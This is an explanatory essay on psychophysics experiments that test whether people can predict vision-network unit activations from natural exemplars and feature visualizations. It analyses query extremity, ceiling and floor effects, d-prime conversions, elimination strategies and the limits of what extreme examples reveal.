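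## What happens when the test images come from the same activation extremes as the examples?

The positive query resembles the references partly because researchers take both from the small group of photographs that activate the unit most. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence of how well people would do with more ordinary photographs.

### How researchers choose the photographs

Borowski and colleagues started with the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers set aside to test trained networks. They cropped each photograph to a square, ranked them all by how strongly they activated the unit, and used only the two ends of the ranking.

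They planned to take the 200 most activating photographs and divide them by rank into ten bins of 20. They would shuffle each bin and deal one photograph from it to each of 20 sets, so that every set had nine references and one query, with the query always from the most extreme bin. They planned to do the same with the 200 least activating photographs. With 20 sets, participants could see different images, so the results would depend less on a few particular pictures.

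Because of a bug, the program put every tenth photograph into the same set instead of every twentieth, so the experiment used only 110 photographs from each end. The negative queries still came from the 20 least activating photographs, but the positive queries came from ranks 91 to 110. This made the positive queries a little less extreme than planned, though still within the top 0.22% of the 50,000. More than 99% of the photographs fell between these extremes, and participants never judged any of them.

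### Why the most activating photographs look alike

If several things raise a unit's activation, the photographs at the top will tend to contain all of them. For example, the unit that adds 8 for a dog's snout and 2 for brown fur reaches 10 only when a photograph shows both. If there are enough photographs of brown dogs, they will fill all the top places, so the references and the positive query will all show brown dogs. A participant will never have to decide whether a white poodle or the flank of a brown horse activates the unit more.

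The most activating photographs may also have similar compositions. The activation is an average over all positions in the image, so a snout that fills the frame should usually produce a higher activation than one in the distance. We would therefore expect many of the top photographs to be close-ups or to repeat the same pattern.

The test images and examples can also share features that don't affect the unit. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) gives the example of a unit that responds to feathers. Its most activating photographs would probably show birds, so they would also contain beaks, claws, and blue sky or greenery. If the positive query comes from the same group, it will probably be another bird, with many of the same incidental details.

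### The grass example with less extreme photographs

Earlier, Paul got 90% of trials right for a unit that responds only to dog snouts, because grass appeared in 90% of the most activating photographs and 10% of the least activating ones. This difference would probably be smaller among photographs from the middle of the activation range, because few of them would show a large dog on a lawn. Some might show a small or half-hidden snout, and others something that looks slightly like one, such as a teddy bear's face.

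Suppose that grass appears in 60% of the mid-range photographs that activate the unit more and 40% of those that activate it less. The formula for someone who uses a single cue now gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}+\frac{0.6-0.4}{2}=0.60.$$

Paul's accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, although neither he nor the unit has changed. A second cue doesn't help him much. If brown objects follow the same 60% and 40% pattern independently of grass, he can use them to break the ties, which make up 48% of trials. This raises his accuracy to 64.8% (0.36 + 0.48 × 0.6), compared with 97.2% on the extreme photographs.

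Someone who looks for snouts should do better than Paul if the snouts are visible. But the trials will be harder for them too, because the two activations are closer together. So a fall in accuracy doesn't prove that people were matching grass. We need to know how large a fall to expect from someone who has a good idea of what the unit responds to.

### The experiment with less extreme queries

Borowski and colleagues planned to test query images with more similar activations. One of them, Zimmermann, did this with Klein and Brendel in 2023, as part of a much larger experiment on whether bigger models and training sets make individual units easier to understand.

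Zimmermann and colleagues tested 767 units in nine models, which ranged in size from Inception V1, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. They included ordinary convolutional networks, vision transformers (which divide an image into patches and relate them to each other), and models trained on 400 million images with captions. The researchers usually picked 84 units per model by drawing a layer at random and then a unit within it. This kept the later layers of convolutional networks, which tend to have more units, from dominating the sample.

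The researchers recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, 76,000 of which passed the quality checks. Among other exclusions, the researchers removed anyone who missed more than one of the five catch trials or finished in under 135 seconds. Each participant completed 40 ordinary trials, and 30 people judged each unit with each kind of reference image. The designers of the Machine Interpretability Score later compared their program with these responses.

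In their main comparison, Zimmermann and colleagues used query images that were even more extreme than those in Borowski and colleagues' experiment. They ranked the roughly 1.28 million photographs in ImageNet's training set by how strongly each activated the unit, then took the references from the top 180 and the positive queries from the next 20, all within the top 0.016%. The training set has about 1,280 photographs for each of its 1,000 categories, so a unit's top 200 could all come from one category. With these queries and natural exemplars as references, participants chose correctly in about 80% of trials for every model.

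The researchers then repeated the experiment with less extreme queries but kept the references at the extremes. They did this for two of the models, ResNet-50 (trained on ImageNet) and Clip ResNet-50 (a similar network trained on images and captions). They chose the queries by activation percentile, the share of photographs that activate the unit less than a given photograph does. The positive query came from the 99th percentile at medium difficulty, the 95th at hard, and the 85th at very hard. The negative queries presumably came from the matching percentiles at the other end.

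With natural exemplars, accuracy fell sharply at medium difficulty and kept falling as the queries became less extreme. Zimmermann and colleagues chart the scores without listing them, and call the first drop "drastic". With feature visualizations, accuracy at medium difficulty was close to chance. The team didn't test them at the harder levels because people had already done fairly badly with them on the easiest queries.

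Zimmermann and colleagues describe the change from easy to medium as small, which is true in the sense that a photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99% of photographs do. But it ranks around 12,800th in the training set, while the easy queries ranked between 181st and 200th. Many more kinds of photograph can appear that far down the ranking, so the positive query is less likely to share the references' background or composition.

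### How large a drop should we expect?

Suppose that Ruth can estimate the activation of any photograph, but each estimate has a random error. She picks the query with the higher estimate, so she goes wrong when her errors outweigh the real gap between the two activations. If $g$ is this gap and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of her errors (a measure of their typical size), and the errors follow a bell curve, then her accuracy is

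$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a value from a standard bell curve is below $z$.

If the unit's activations also follow a bell curve, we can calculate the gap at each level of difficulty. In the table, I give the gap in standard deviations of the activations and assume that the negative query is as far below the average as the positive query is above it. One version of Ruth has errors of 1 standard deviation. The other has errors of 6.1, which I chose so that she scores 80% on the easiest queries, as real participants did.

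| Difficulty | Percentile of positive query | Gap between queries | Accuracy with errors of 1 | Accuracy with errors of 6.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99.985 | 7.2 | nearly 100% | 80% |
| Medium | 99 | 4.7 | nearly 100% | 71% |
| Hard | 95 | 3.3 | 99% | 65% |
| Very hard | 85 | 2.1 | 93% | 60% |

These are calculations, not experimental results. In this model, someone with a fairly good idea of the unit should hardly notice the change from easy to medium. A person could score 80% on the easiest queries even with errors six times as large as the usual variation between photographs.

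Real activations don't follow a bell curve exactly, and an average of 80% may combine units that people understand well with others for which they guess. But if people had understood some units well, their accuracy on those units should have stayed high at medium difficulty. The sharp drop is therefore good evidence that most participants didn't have a precise idea of what the units respond to. It doesn't show whether they had a vague but correct idea or matched incidental details, because accuracy would fall in either case.

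### Did easy units stay easy?

For almost all units, people did best on the easy queries, which used images from the activation extremes, and worst on the hard ones. But accuracy fell much more for some units than for others, and Zimmermann and colleagues found that a high score on the easy queries didn't reliably predict a small drop.

The weak relationship between a unit's first score and its loss doesn't establish this by itself. If every unit had lost exactly 15 percentage points, the two would be unrelated, yet the easiest units would still be the easiest. But the losses differed between units, so two units with the same score on easy queries could score very differently on harder ones.

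Some of that difference must be luck. If a unit's true accuracy were 80% on easy queries and 65% on harder ones, the loss measured with 30 answers per unit would typically be off by about 11 percentage points. Units with the highest measured scores will also tend to score lower on a second test, because some of them were lucky on the first. The researchers meant to test the same 80 units at every level, but a selection mistake meant that only 63 were the same throughout. They checked those 63 separately and found the same rapid decline in average accuracy.

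The experiment gives no support for assuming that people can predict how a unit responds to ordinary photographs just because it scores among the highest on extreme queries. This matters to researchers who use those scores to choose which units to study, even though noise makes it hard to say how often the assumption would be wrong.

### Could milder photographs activate the unit for a different reason?

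Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder trials were unfair. A unit might respond very strongly to one kind of image and moderately to another. If the references showed only the first kind and the positive query showed the second, participants could not work out the answer.

They reasoned that such a unit might have a separate small peak among its highest activations. To look for such peaks, they plotted the activations of 15 randomly chosen units from Inception V1. Each plot had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, so they expected the milder queries to activate the units for similar reasons to the extreme ones.

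One peak is weak evidence for this. Suppose a unit's average activation is 4 for dogs' faces, 2 for car bodies and 0 for everything else, and individual photographs vary around each average with a standard deviation of 1. Dogs' faces appear in 0.5% of photographs and car bodies in 5%, and no photograph contains both. A plot of all the activations has one peak near 0 and then declines smoothly, because the two smaller groups overlap with the rest and are too small to form their own peaks.

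Of the 0.016% of photographs that activate this unit most strongly, about 98% show dogs' faces. Around the 99th percentile, about 73% show car bodies and 11% show dogs' faces. A participant would see nine dogs and reasonably conclude that the unit responds to dogs, but at medium difficulty the positive query would usually be a car.

One such unit, in *Feature Visualization*, responded to two types of animal face and to car bodies, although its strongest responses included both faces and cars. The 15 plotted units also came from a different network than the two in the difficulty experiment. The check makes a separate group of very strong responses less likely in Inception V1, but it can't rule out mixed selectivity, where a unit responds to several unrelated things.

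Whether this makes the harder trials unfair depends on what we want to measure. Participants who fail to predict the car have used the examples sensibly, but they would still be wrong to think that the unit responds only to dogs. If the aim is to test whether extreme examples teach people how a unit behaves in general, the trial is fair, and the failure shows that these examples left something out.

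### Do natural exemplars have an unfair advantage?

Drawing references and queries from the same extremes also affects the comparison between natural exemplars and feature visualizations. Participants did better with natural exemplars in Experiment I, but Borowski and colleagues acknowledge that one might call this comparison unfair because the query images were also highly activating photographs.

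They reply that testing people on photographs makes sense because researchers mainly want to explain how units behave on natural images. They also point out that supporters of feature visualization often see an advantage in images that don't have to look natural, since these supposedly show more precisely what a unit responds to. If that were true, people should be able to use these images to predict responses to photographs.

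This is a good reason to use photographs as queries, but it doesn't explain why they should be the ones that activate the unit most. A natural exemplar resembles the positive query partly because both are photographs and partly because both are among the images that activate the unit most. A researcher who wants to explain a unit's behaviour on natural images has to accept the resemblance that comes from using photographs, but the researchers could have reduced the rest by choosing queries with less extreme activations.

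The 2023 experiment used milder queries, and natural exemplars seem to have kept some of their advantage. At medium difficulty, accuracy with feature visualizations was close to chance, but accuracy with natural exemplars must have been above chance, since it fell further at the hard level. This suggests that the advantage doesn't depend entirely on the most extreme queries. But photographs at the 99th percentile may still share backgrounds and objects with the references, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from incidental content.

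Borowski and colleagues also found that the feature visualizations activated the units about ten times as strongly as the reference photographs did. They tried to match the photographs' activations by stopping the optimisation early. The resulting images looked no more like photographs, had much less colour contrast, and showed hardly anything meaningful, so matching the activations wouldn't have made the comparison fairer in any useful way.

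Geirhos and colleagues offer a different explanation for the advantage of natural exemplars, based on how the network processes the two kinds of image. They studied units in the last layer of Inception V1, which each stand for one ImageNet category, so it was clear what each unit should respond to. For ten categories, they compared the activity that feature visualizations and photographs produced in the earlier layers. They scaled the similarity from 0, the level for photographs from different categories, to 1, the level for photographs from the same category.

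Feature visualizations scored about 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last third. A score of 0 means that a visualization for the cat unit, for example, produced activity no more like that of cat photographs than aeroplane photographs did. If units in the middle of the network behave the same way, feature visualizations might be less helpful because they activate the unit for different reasons than photographs do. The advantage of natural exemplars would then be partly justified.

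### What can't we learn from the extremes?

Geirhos and colleagues also considered a person who has only the images that activate a unit most and least, and both activations. They proved that no method lets this person reliably tell whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum for every possible unit of a neural network.

A simple example shows why. Suppose that $x$ is the share of a picture that a dog's snout fills, from 0 to 1, and that two units have the activations

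$$f_1(x)=\max(0,\,2x-1), \qquad f_2(x)=\min(1,\,2x).$$

Both units have an activation of 0 when there is no snout and 1 when a snout fills the picture. Reference images from these extremes would look the same for both units, and a participant could easily choose between a picture full of snout and one without any. But when the snout fills half the picture, the first unit's activation is 0 and the second's is 1, and the extreme images don't show this difference.

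The proof concerns feature visualizations, but Geirhos and colleagues explain that it extends to natural exemplars. Showing five or ten of the most activating photographs wouldn't solve the problem, because two units can respond identically to all of them and still respond very differently to similar pictures. In their analysis, prediction is possible only in very restricted cases, such as when the activation never changes or depends linearly on a single input.

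Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone could build a network in which the extremes are misleading. They added a component to each unit in one layer of ResNet-50 that stayed at zero for ordinary photographs but became active when the unit's activation was unusually high. The feature visualizations of all 512 units in the layer then looked almost identical, while the network's accuracy on ImageNet didn't change. According to them, the same method could make the most activating photographs misleading too, if the component became active above, say, the 95th percentile. A participant could then answer correctly on every trial that used extreme photographs and still be wrong about how the unit responds to the other 95% of photographs.

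The proof is consistent with Borowski and colleagues' finding that people could predict activations from extreme images. Geirhos and colleagues point out that those participants had an easier task, because the researchers chose the two queries from opposite extremes instead of drawing photographs at random. People can also be right about a particular unit because their assumptions happen to fit it. The proof shows only that the extremes can't guarantee this fit, and that there is always another possible unit with the same extremes for which the assumptions would fail.

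How much this matters in practice depends on how many such units trained networks contain. The proof covers the worst case, and Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often training produces it. The counterexamples are simple functions, so there is no obvious reason a network couldn't learn them. But if most units respond more strongly the more of a feature a picture contains, people could often put two pictures in the right order without knowing either activation. Ordering the pictures is enough for the standard trial, and it works for both of the snout units above, except when the two activations are equal.

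Geirhos and colleagues found preliminary evidence that simpler units are easier for people to predict. They took human scores for 84 units of Inception V1 from the 2023 study and estimated how close each unit was to a linear function. They started from highly activating photographs, changed them step by step to raise the activation further, and measured how much the direction of the change turned between steps. Units whose direction turned less tended to have higher scores, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between turning and score, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. But the relationship was clear only for the first few steps, and the human scores came from trials with extreme queries, so the result doesn't establish whether people would also be better at predicting the simpler units' responses to ordinary photographs.

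## What do near-perfect scores on easy trials hide?

Extreme queries also make the trials easy, which can create a ceiling effect, where most scores are so close to the maximum that differences are hard to detect.

In the earlier calculation, Ruth's estimates had random errors of 1 standard deviation, measured against the usual variation in activation between photographs. Suppose that another participant, Clara, makes errors twice as large. The same formula gives their accuracy at each level of difficulty:

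| Difficulty | Percentile of positive query | Ruth | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99.985 | nearly 100% | 99.5% |
| Medium | 99 | nearly 100% | 95% |
| Hard | 95 | 99% | 88% |
| Very hard | 85 | 93% | 77% |

On the easiest queries, Clara would complete 45 trials without a mistake about 79% of the time. An experimenter who used only those queries would probably conclude that she and Ruth understand the unit equally well.

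### Measuring sensitivity instead of percentage correct

A gain of one percentage point means more near 100% than near 50%. Someone who improves from 98% to 99% has halved their mistakes, while someone who improves from 50% to 51% has hardly changed. The sensitivity index, written $d'$ and pronounced "d-prime", takes this into account. It comes from signal detection theory, which Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, describe as applicable wherever people have to tell two types of stimuli apart. For a choice between two options,

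$$d'=\sqrt{2}\;z(p),$$

where $p$ is the proportion correct and $z(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share $p$ of the curve below it. Guessing gives $z(0.5)=0$, so $d'$ is 0 as well.

The formula assumes that the participant forms a noisy impression of how well each photograph fits the references, then picks the one that seems to fit better. $d'$ is the distance between the average impressions of positive and negative queries, measured in standard deviations of the noise. The formula includes $\sqrt{2}$ because comparing two impressions combines the noise from both. In the calculation for Ruth and Clara, $d'$ is the gap in activation divided by the size of their errors.

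Participants in Experiment I scored 92% with natural exemplars, which gives a $z$ of 1.405 and a $d'$ of about 1.99. They scored 82% with feature visualizations, which gives a $z$ of 0.915 and a $d'$ of about 1.29. Sensitivity was therefore about 50% higher with natural exemplars, a larger advantage than one would expect from the ten-point difference in accuracy. Borowski and colleagues give margins of error of ± 2 percentage points for natural exemplars and ± 4 for feature visualizations, which makes the first result look twice as precise. Converted to $d'$, the ranges are 1.81 to 2.20 and 1.09 to 1.53, which are almost equally wide.

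Correcting for guessing does not spread out the top scores relative to the rest. *Low-priority items are held in visual working memory*, which describes an experiment on memory for colours, corrects two-choice scores with the formula $q=2p-1$. This turns 50% into 0 and 92% into 0.84, but it stretches the whole scale equally. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an experiment on feature visualization with 174 participants and analyses the log-odds of a correct choice, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Log-odds stretch the top of the scale more than the middle, much as $d'$ does.

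Neither $d'$ nor log-odds can recover a difference that the trials didn't measure. A perfect score has an infinite $d'$, so researchers have to adjust the score first. *Audiovisual task switching rapidly modulates sound encoding in mouse auditory cortex*, whose mice often had perfect hit rates, adds half a success to the successes and one trial to the total. If we adjust two-choice scores in the same way, ten correct answers out of ten give a $d'$ of 2.39, while 30 out of 30 give 3.03. These values differ only because the number of trials differs. Values above about 3 are very hard to measure, according to *The Association Between the Processing of Binaural Temporal-Fine-Structure Information and Audiometric Threshold*, an analysis of hearing tests. In a two-choice task, a $d'$ of 3 corresponds to about 98% correct.

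Converting an average accuracy to $d'$ can also mislead. If people got half of the units right 99.9% of the time and the other half 84.1% of the time, their average accuracy would be 92%, which converts to a $d'$ of 1.99. But the average of the two groups' $d'$ values would be about 2.9. The figures for Experiment I are therefore best used to compare two kinds of reference image, not to estimate people's sensitivity to a typical unit.

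### How much of one unit's score is luck?

Each of the 45 units in Experiment I has only ten answers per kind of reference image. The chance that all ten are correct depends on the unit's true accuracy, meaning the share of correct answers that a very large number of participants would give:

| True accuracy | Chance of 10 out of 10 | Chance of 30 out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% | 4% |
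| 95% | 60% | 21% |
| 98% | 82% | 55% |

A perfect score from ten people could therefore come from anything between a moderately easy unit and one that nobody ever gets wrong. A perfect score on thirty answers, the number per unit in the 2023 comparison of nine models, would rule out a true accuracy of 80% but couldn't separate 95% from 98%.

Suppose that all 45 units had been equally easy, with a true accuracy of 92%. About 20 of them would still have had perfect scores, about 17 would have had nine correct answers, and about eight would have had eight or fewer. Anyone who sorted these units into easier and harder ones, then looked for what the easier ones had in common, would be trying to explain differences that were due to chance.

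But luck doesn't explain every low score. For one unit from the last block, only four of ten participants were right when they saw natural exemplars, although nine were right when they saw feature visualizations. If the true accuracy were 92% for every unit, only about one experiment in 500 would have a score of four or lower among its 45 units. Ten answers per unit are enough to identify one that is much harder than the rest, but too few to rank the easy ones.

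Ranking units takes more answers when the trials are easy, because the same difference in sensitivity is harder to detect. Researchers would need about 430 answers per unit to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between true accuracies of 90% and 95% at the 5% significance level. They would need only about 240 per unit to detect the difference between 69% and 80%, which is almost as large when measured as $d'$.

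### Were hand-picked units really no easier?

Papers on feature visualization usually illustrate the method with units the researchers selected, which may not be typical. Borowski and colleagues compared their nine hand-picked units with the 36 random ones. Participants did slightly better on the hand-picked units, but the difference wasn't significant for natural exemplars (p = .59) or feature visualizations (p = .18). Borowski and colleagues concluded that selection makes little difference.

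A p-value of .59 means that chance alone would often produce a difference at least as large as the observed one, but it doesn't show that the real difference is zero. With natural exemplars, scores are so close to the maximum that a real difference is hard to detect. If people answered correctly for 92% of random units and 96% of hand-picked ones, their sensitivity would be 1.99 for the random units and 2.48 for the hand-picked ones. But with only nine hand-picked units per participant, the extra four percentage points would add about one correct answer for every three participants.

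Accuracy with feature visualizations was 82%, which left plenty of room for a higher score. The small number of trials is a more likely problem. If each answer were independent, chance alone would typically shift the difference between the two groups of units by four or five percentage points.

Selection did have a significant effect when both kinds of reference image were analyzed together (p = .035). Borowski and colleagues take the three results to mean that any effect is small. The combined analysis is only weak evidence of an effect, because p = .035 is close to the usual threshold of .05 and the researchers ran several tests. It also compares averages across ten participants, so it is more informative about whether other people would find these nine units easier than about whether other hand-picked units would be easier.

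All nine hand-picked units came from the network's pooling branches, whereas the random units came from all four kinds of branch, so even a large and reliable difference between the two groups could have been due to the branch. The experiment rules out that people understand hand-picked units and merely guess about the rest, but it doesn't show whether they understand the hand-picked ones more precisely.

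### Why did nine models get similar scores?

In the 2023 comparison, Zimmermann and colleagues found few significant differences between the nine models on the easiest queries. The models averaged about 80% with natural exemplars, so a model whose units were far easier to predict could have scored higher. A ceiling on the averages therefore can't explain their similar scores.

Before collecting the main data, Zimmermann and colleagues decided that a difference of ten percentage points would matter in practice, and they calculated how many units they needed to detect one. The experiment could still have missed smaller differences. Even at 80%, a gain in percentage points requires a larger change in $d'$ than an equal loss. For a model to gain ten points, its units' $d'$ would have to rise by 0.62, from 1.19 to 1.81, while a fall of 0.45 would lose ten points. The experiment was therefore somewhat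 better at detecting that newer models had become harder to understand than that they had become easier.

Scores for individual units may also be at the ceiling when the average isn't. In an extreme case, people would always choose correctly for 60% of a model's units and guess for the other 40%, giving an average of 80%. If a new model made the first group clear enough that people could also predict moderate activations, the average on the easiest queries would still be 80%. Zimmermann and colleagues found considerable differences between units of the same model, though probably not this large.

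Harder queries would reveal such an improvement, but the researchers used them for only two of the nine models, so it is unknown whether the other seven would stay level on harder trials. The lower scores with feature visualizations suggest that some differences exist. With these images, a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input did significantly better than every other model except Inception V1, but it had no such lead with natural exemplars.

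We would expect this result if higher scores had hidden some of the differences between models. But researchers had already argued that this kind of training produces clearer feature visualizations, so the result may reflect the quality of the synthetic images rather than how understandable the units are.

### Measuring accuracy at several levels of difficulty

Psychologists usually avoid the ceiling by repeating a two-choice task at many levels of difficulty. *A General Framework for Inferring Bayesian Ideal Observer Models from Psychophysical Data* gives the example of people who judge which of two stimuli moves faster. The experimenter keeps one stimulus at a fixed speed, varies the speed of the other, and plots how often people call the varied one faster. This curve is called a psychometric function.

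For a unit, the horizontal axis could be the gap $g$ between the activations of the two query images. A simple curve for accuracy is

$$p(g)=\frac{\lambda}{2}+(1-\lambda)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

The second part is the formula for Ruth's accuracy, where $\sigma$ is the size of her errors. The new number $\lambda$ is the share of trials on which a participant isn't paying attention and guesses. Without $\lambda$, a single careless mistake on a very easy trial could make a precise participant look imprecise. Participants in Experiment I missed about 1% of catch trials, and since half of all guesses are right, $\lambda$ was probably about 2%.

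Researchers can then compare thresholds, such as the gap at which people choose correctly 75% of the time. Ignoring lapses of attention, Clara's threshold is 1.9 standard deviations of the activations, twice Ruth's 0.95, although their scores on the easiest queries were almost the same. Researchers can also compare slopes, which show how quickly accuracy changes with difficulty. The experiment on memory for colours similarly sorted its trials into nine levels of difficulty, by how much the wrong colour differed from the right one, and tested whether the effect of difficulty on accuracy varied between conditions.

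A curve shows how far people's predictions extend beyond the extremes, but not what those predictions are based on. In the earlier example, Paul, who looks for grass, scored 90% on extreme photographs and 60% on less extreme ones. Someone who had the right idea about the unit but made errors of 4 standard deviations would have a curve that is hard to tell apart from Paul's, scoring 90% on the easiest queries and 64% on the hardest ones in the table above.

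Adding difficulty levels also makes the experiment more expensive. To test nine models with 84 units each, natural exemplars as references and 30 answers per unit, researchers need 22,680 answers from 567 participants. With five difficulty levels and new participants for each, they need 113,400 answers from 2,835 people. Each usable answer in the 2023 experiment cost roughly 16 cents, so at that rate the larger experiment would cost about $18,000.

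Researchers who only want to compare models could spread the same 30 answers per unit over five levels, six at each. A model's average at each level would still combine 504 answers, and chance would typically move it by about two percentage points. But researchers would learn very little about any single unit from six answers per level, so if they want to find out which units people understand, they can't easily avoid collecting the full number of answers at every level.

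Another way to save trials is a staircase, which makes the next trial harder after correct answers and easier after mistakes. *Discrimination tasks in simulated low-dose CT noise* describes using staircases to find a difficulty at which people answer correctly about 80% of the time. This would be awkward for activation prediction, because a participant who judged the same unit many times, with feedback after each trial, would learn about the unit. Researchers could instead set each new participant's difficulty based on how previous participants did on the same unit.

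### When the trials are too hard

Harder trials can create the opposite problem, a floor effect. When people mostly guess, scores gather around 50% and differences disappear again. Researchers would need almost 800 answers to have an 80% chance of showing that a true accuracy of 55% is better than guessing. Someone who guesses on all 30 trials for each unit will get 20 or more right on about 5% of units.

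In the 2023 experiment, accuracy with feature visualizations was already close to this 50% floor at medium difficulty, so testing them on harder queries would have revealed little. It could also have made the comparison with natural exemplars misleading, because accuracy with those would have fallen towards 50% too. The gap between the two would then have shrunk even if natural exemplars were still more useful whenever people could do the task at all.

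People who guess score about 50% on average, but someone who relies on a misleading cue can do worse, as Paul would if the experimenter put grass only in the negative queries. A score well below 50%, based on enough answers, would therefore be strong evidence that people had learned something wrong from the references.

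## How do participants' strategies and the trial format change the score?

People can answer correctly in a trial by ruling out the negative query, because exactly one of the two photographs is right and the weakly activating references stay on screen for comparison.

### Choosing by elimination

For the unit that responds to a mixture of bicycles, lace and sunsets, a participant might see nothing that the nine strongly activating images have in common. But she might notice that all nine weakly activating images show a small object on a white background. If one query image is a teapot on a white background and the other is a street market, she can rule out the teapot and choose the market without being able to say why a market would activate the unit.

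If she recognises the negative query in a share $r$ of trials and guesses in the rest, her accuracy is

$$r+\frac{1-r}{2}=\frac{1+r}{2}.$$

She would have to recognise the negative query in 84% of trials to match the 92% that participants achieved with natural exemplars in Experiment I.

A few participants in Experiment I used this strategy. They told Borowski and colleagues afterwards that comparing the two sets of references had been crucial, and that the choice became trivial when they could easily identify the negative query.

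Elimination requires some knowledge of the unit, but it may not be knowledge of how the unit affects the rest of the network. Borowski and colleagues measured activations just before a ReLU, a step that replaces every negative number with zero. The weakly activating images had negative activations on average, so they show what pushes the channel below zero. Later layers receive a zero whether the value was slightly or strongly negative, so a participant who learns to recognise strongly negative images may have learned a difference that those layers never receive.

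### One reference image or eighteen

These comments led Borowski and colleagues to run a follow-up, Experiment II, which also included lay people. It used four schemes for the reference images: one strongly activating image, one strongly and one weakly activating image, nine strongly activating images, or nine of each kind.

The 23 participants judged 80 units from five of the network's nine main blocks. The researchers divided the units into four sets of 20 and rotated the sets across the schemes, so that no single scheme got all the easiest units. Each participant completed 20 trials for each combination of scheme and type of reference image, or 160 in all.

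| References shown | Natural exemplars | Feature visualizations |
|---|---|---|
| One strongly activating image | 73% (± 4) | 64% (± 5) |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating images | 91% (± 3) | 72% (± 4) |

The two schemes in between tended to produce intermediate scores, though not every difference was statistically significant. Participants scored higher with natural exemplars than with feature visualizations in all four schemes.

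When scores are converted to $d'$, sensitivity rose from 0.87 to 1.90 with natural exemplars and from 0.51 to 0.82 with feature visualizations. A score from this task therefore partly measures how much help the participant got, so scores from experiments that show different numbers of references aren't directly comparable.

The experiment can't tell us how much of the gain came from elimination. Suppose that with one reference, people recognise the positive query in 46% of trials and guess in the rest, which gives 73%. There are at least two ways to get from there to 91%:

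- The extra images give people a better idea of what activates the unit, so they recognise the positive query in 82% of trials and guess in the other 18%.
- People recognise the positive query no more often than before, but in two thirds of the remaining trials they recognise the negative query and rule it out.

Comparing the schemes with and without weakly activating references doesn't separate elimination from understanding either, because those references help people both recognise the negative query and work out what activates the unit. If the strongly activating pictures show dogs on grass and the weakly activating ones show cows on grass, Ruth can conclude that grass isn't the reason for the difference. Removing the weakly activating references doesn't prevent elimination either, since people can still reject a query that looks nothing like the strongly activating ones. A fifth scheme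 with only weakly activating references would have shown how well people can score without any example of what the unit responds to.

A smaller problem is that the schemes used slightly different query images. When there was one reference, the researchers drew it and the positive query from the 40 most activating photographs. With nine references of each kind, the positive query ranked between 91st and 110th because of the programming error in the original sampling. If this made any difference, it probably made the trials with one reference easier, so it can't explain why people did worse on them.

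### What do people learn during the experiment?

Experiment II's scheme with nine references of each kind was the same as in Experiment I, and accuracy with natural exemplars was almost the same (91% and 92%). But accuracy with feature visualizations was only 72%, compared with 82% in Experiment I. This gap is larger than we would expect from the margins of error. The two experiments used mostly different units, which may fully explain the gap. Practice may also have contributed. In Experiment I, participants completed all 45 trials with feature visualizations in the same format, while in Experiment II they completed only 20 in each of four formats. Feature visualizations look strange at first, so people may need more practice with them than with photographs.

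Participants could learn from the green frame that followed every trial. Lay participants in particular told Borowski and colleagues that this feedback had helped them learn new strategies.

Feedback on a single trial can teach people which kinds of comparison tend to give the right answer, but not much about the unit itself, which they will see only once or twice more, with different photographs. If Paul starts by looking for objects and notices that he would have been right more often by matching colours, he will switch to colours. His score will rise over the experiment, although he understands each new unit no better than the first. Feedback could also teach Ruth to look for small details that most of the references share. Comparing early and late trials would show whether people improved, but not which of these lessons they had learned.

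Borowski and colleagues repeated some trials at the end of Experiment I to check whether people answered consistently. Each participant saw six trials again for each type of reference image. Accuracy rose most in the condition without references, rose slightly with natural exemplars, and fell slightly with feature visualizations. Many participants said they remembered the repeated trials.

Memory would explain the pattern in the condition without references. In that condition, about half of people's first answers were wrong, and the green frame then showed them the right one. Someone who remembered every frame would repeat their correct answers and reverse their wrong ones, so their accuracy would rise from 50% to 100% while only half of their answers stayed the same. Consistency was only moderate in this condition but high in the other two. With natural exemplars, most first answers were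 already right, so remembering the frames could improve accuracy very little.

We shouldn't read much into the exact sizes of these changes. Ten participants with six trials each gave only 60 answers per condition, so chance alone would typically shift the difference between two scores near 50% by about nine percentage points. It is also unclear how the researchers chose the trials, because their appendix describes the selection as random in one place and as the three highest-confidence and three lowest-confidence trials in another. Still, the result shows that a repeated trial can't measure understanding if participants have already seen the answer.

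Practice had little effect on how intuitive people found feature visualizations. Before and after Experiment II, participants saw feature visualizations and strongly activating photographs for three units. They used a slider from −100 to 100 to rate how intuitive the visualizations were as an explanation of the photographs. The average rating was close to neutral, and it rose significantly for only one of the three units.

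Later experiments limited repetition more strictly. Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) never showed a participant the same unit twice within a task, and they barred people from taking part again because they might have learned from their first attempt. Technical problems let some people repeat the experiment anyway, and the researchers rejected 10,570 responses for this reason alone. But they gave feedback after every trial, so participants could still discover over the 40 main trials which comparisons worked.

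### Do experts do better?

In Borowski and colleagues' Experiment II, the average scores of the 10 experts and 13 lay people didn't differ significantly (F(1,21) = 0.6, p = .44). The researchers had expected the experts, who knew about convolutional networks, to do better. Natural exemplars helped both groups more than feature visualizations did.

With such a small sample, the experiment could have missed a real difference between experts and lay people. If participants' overall scores have a standard deviation of five percentage points within each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about six points, but only a little more than a 25% chance of detecting a difference of three points. The assumed standard deviation leaves room for moderate differences in ability, since chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3.4 points over 160 trials.

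Under the same assumption, the 95% confidence interval runs from a three-point lead for one group to a six-point lead for the other. A very large advantage for experts is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is quite possible. The groups differed in more than expertise, since lay people received simpler instructions and earned €10 an hour while experts earned €15.

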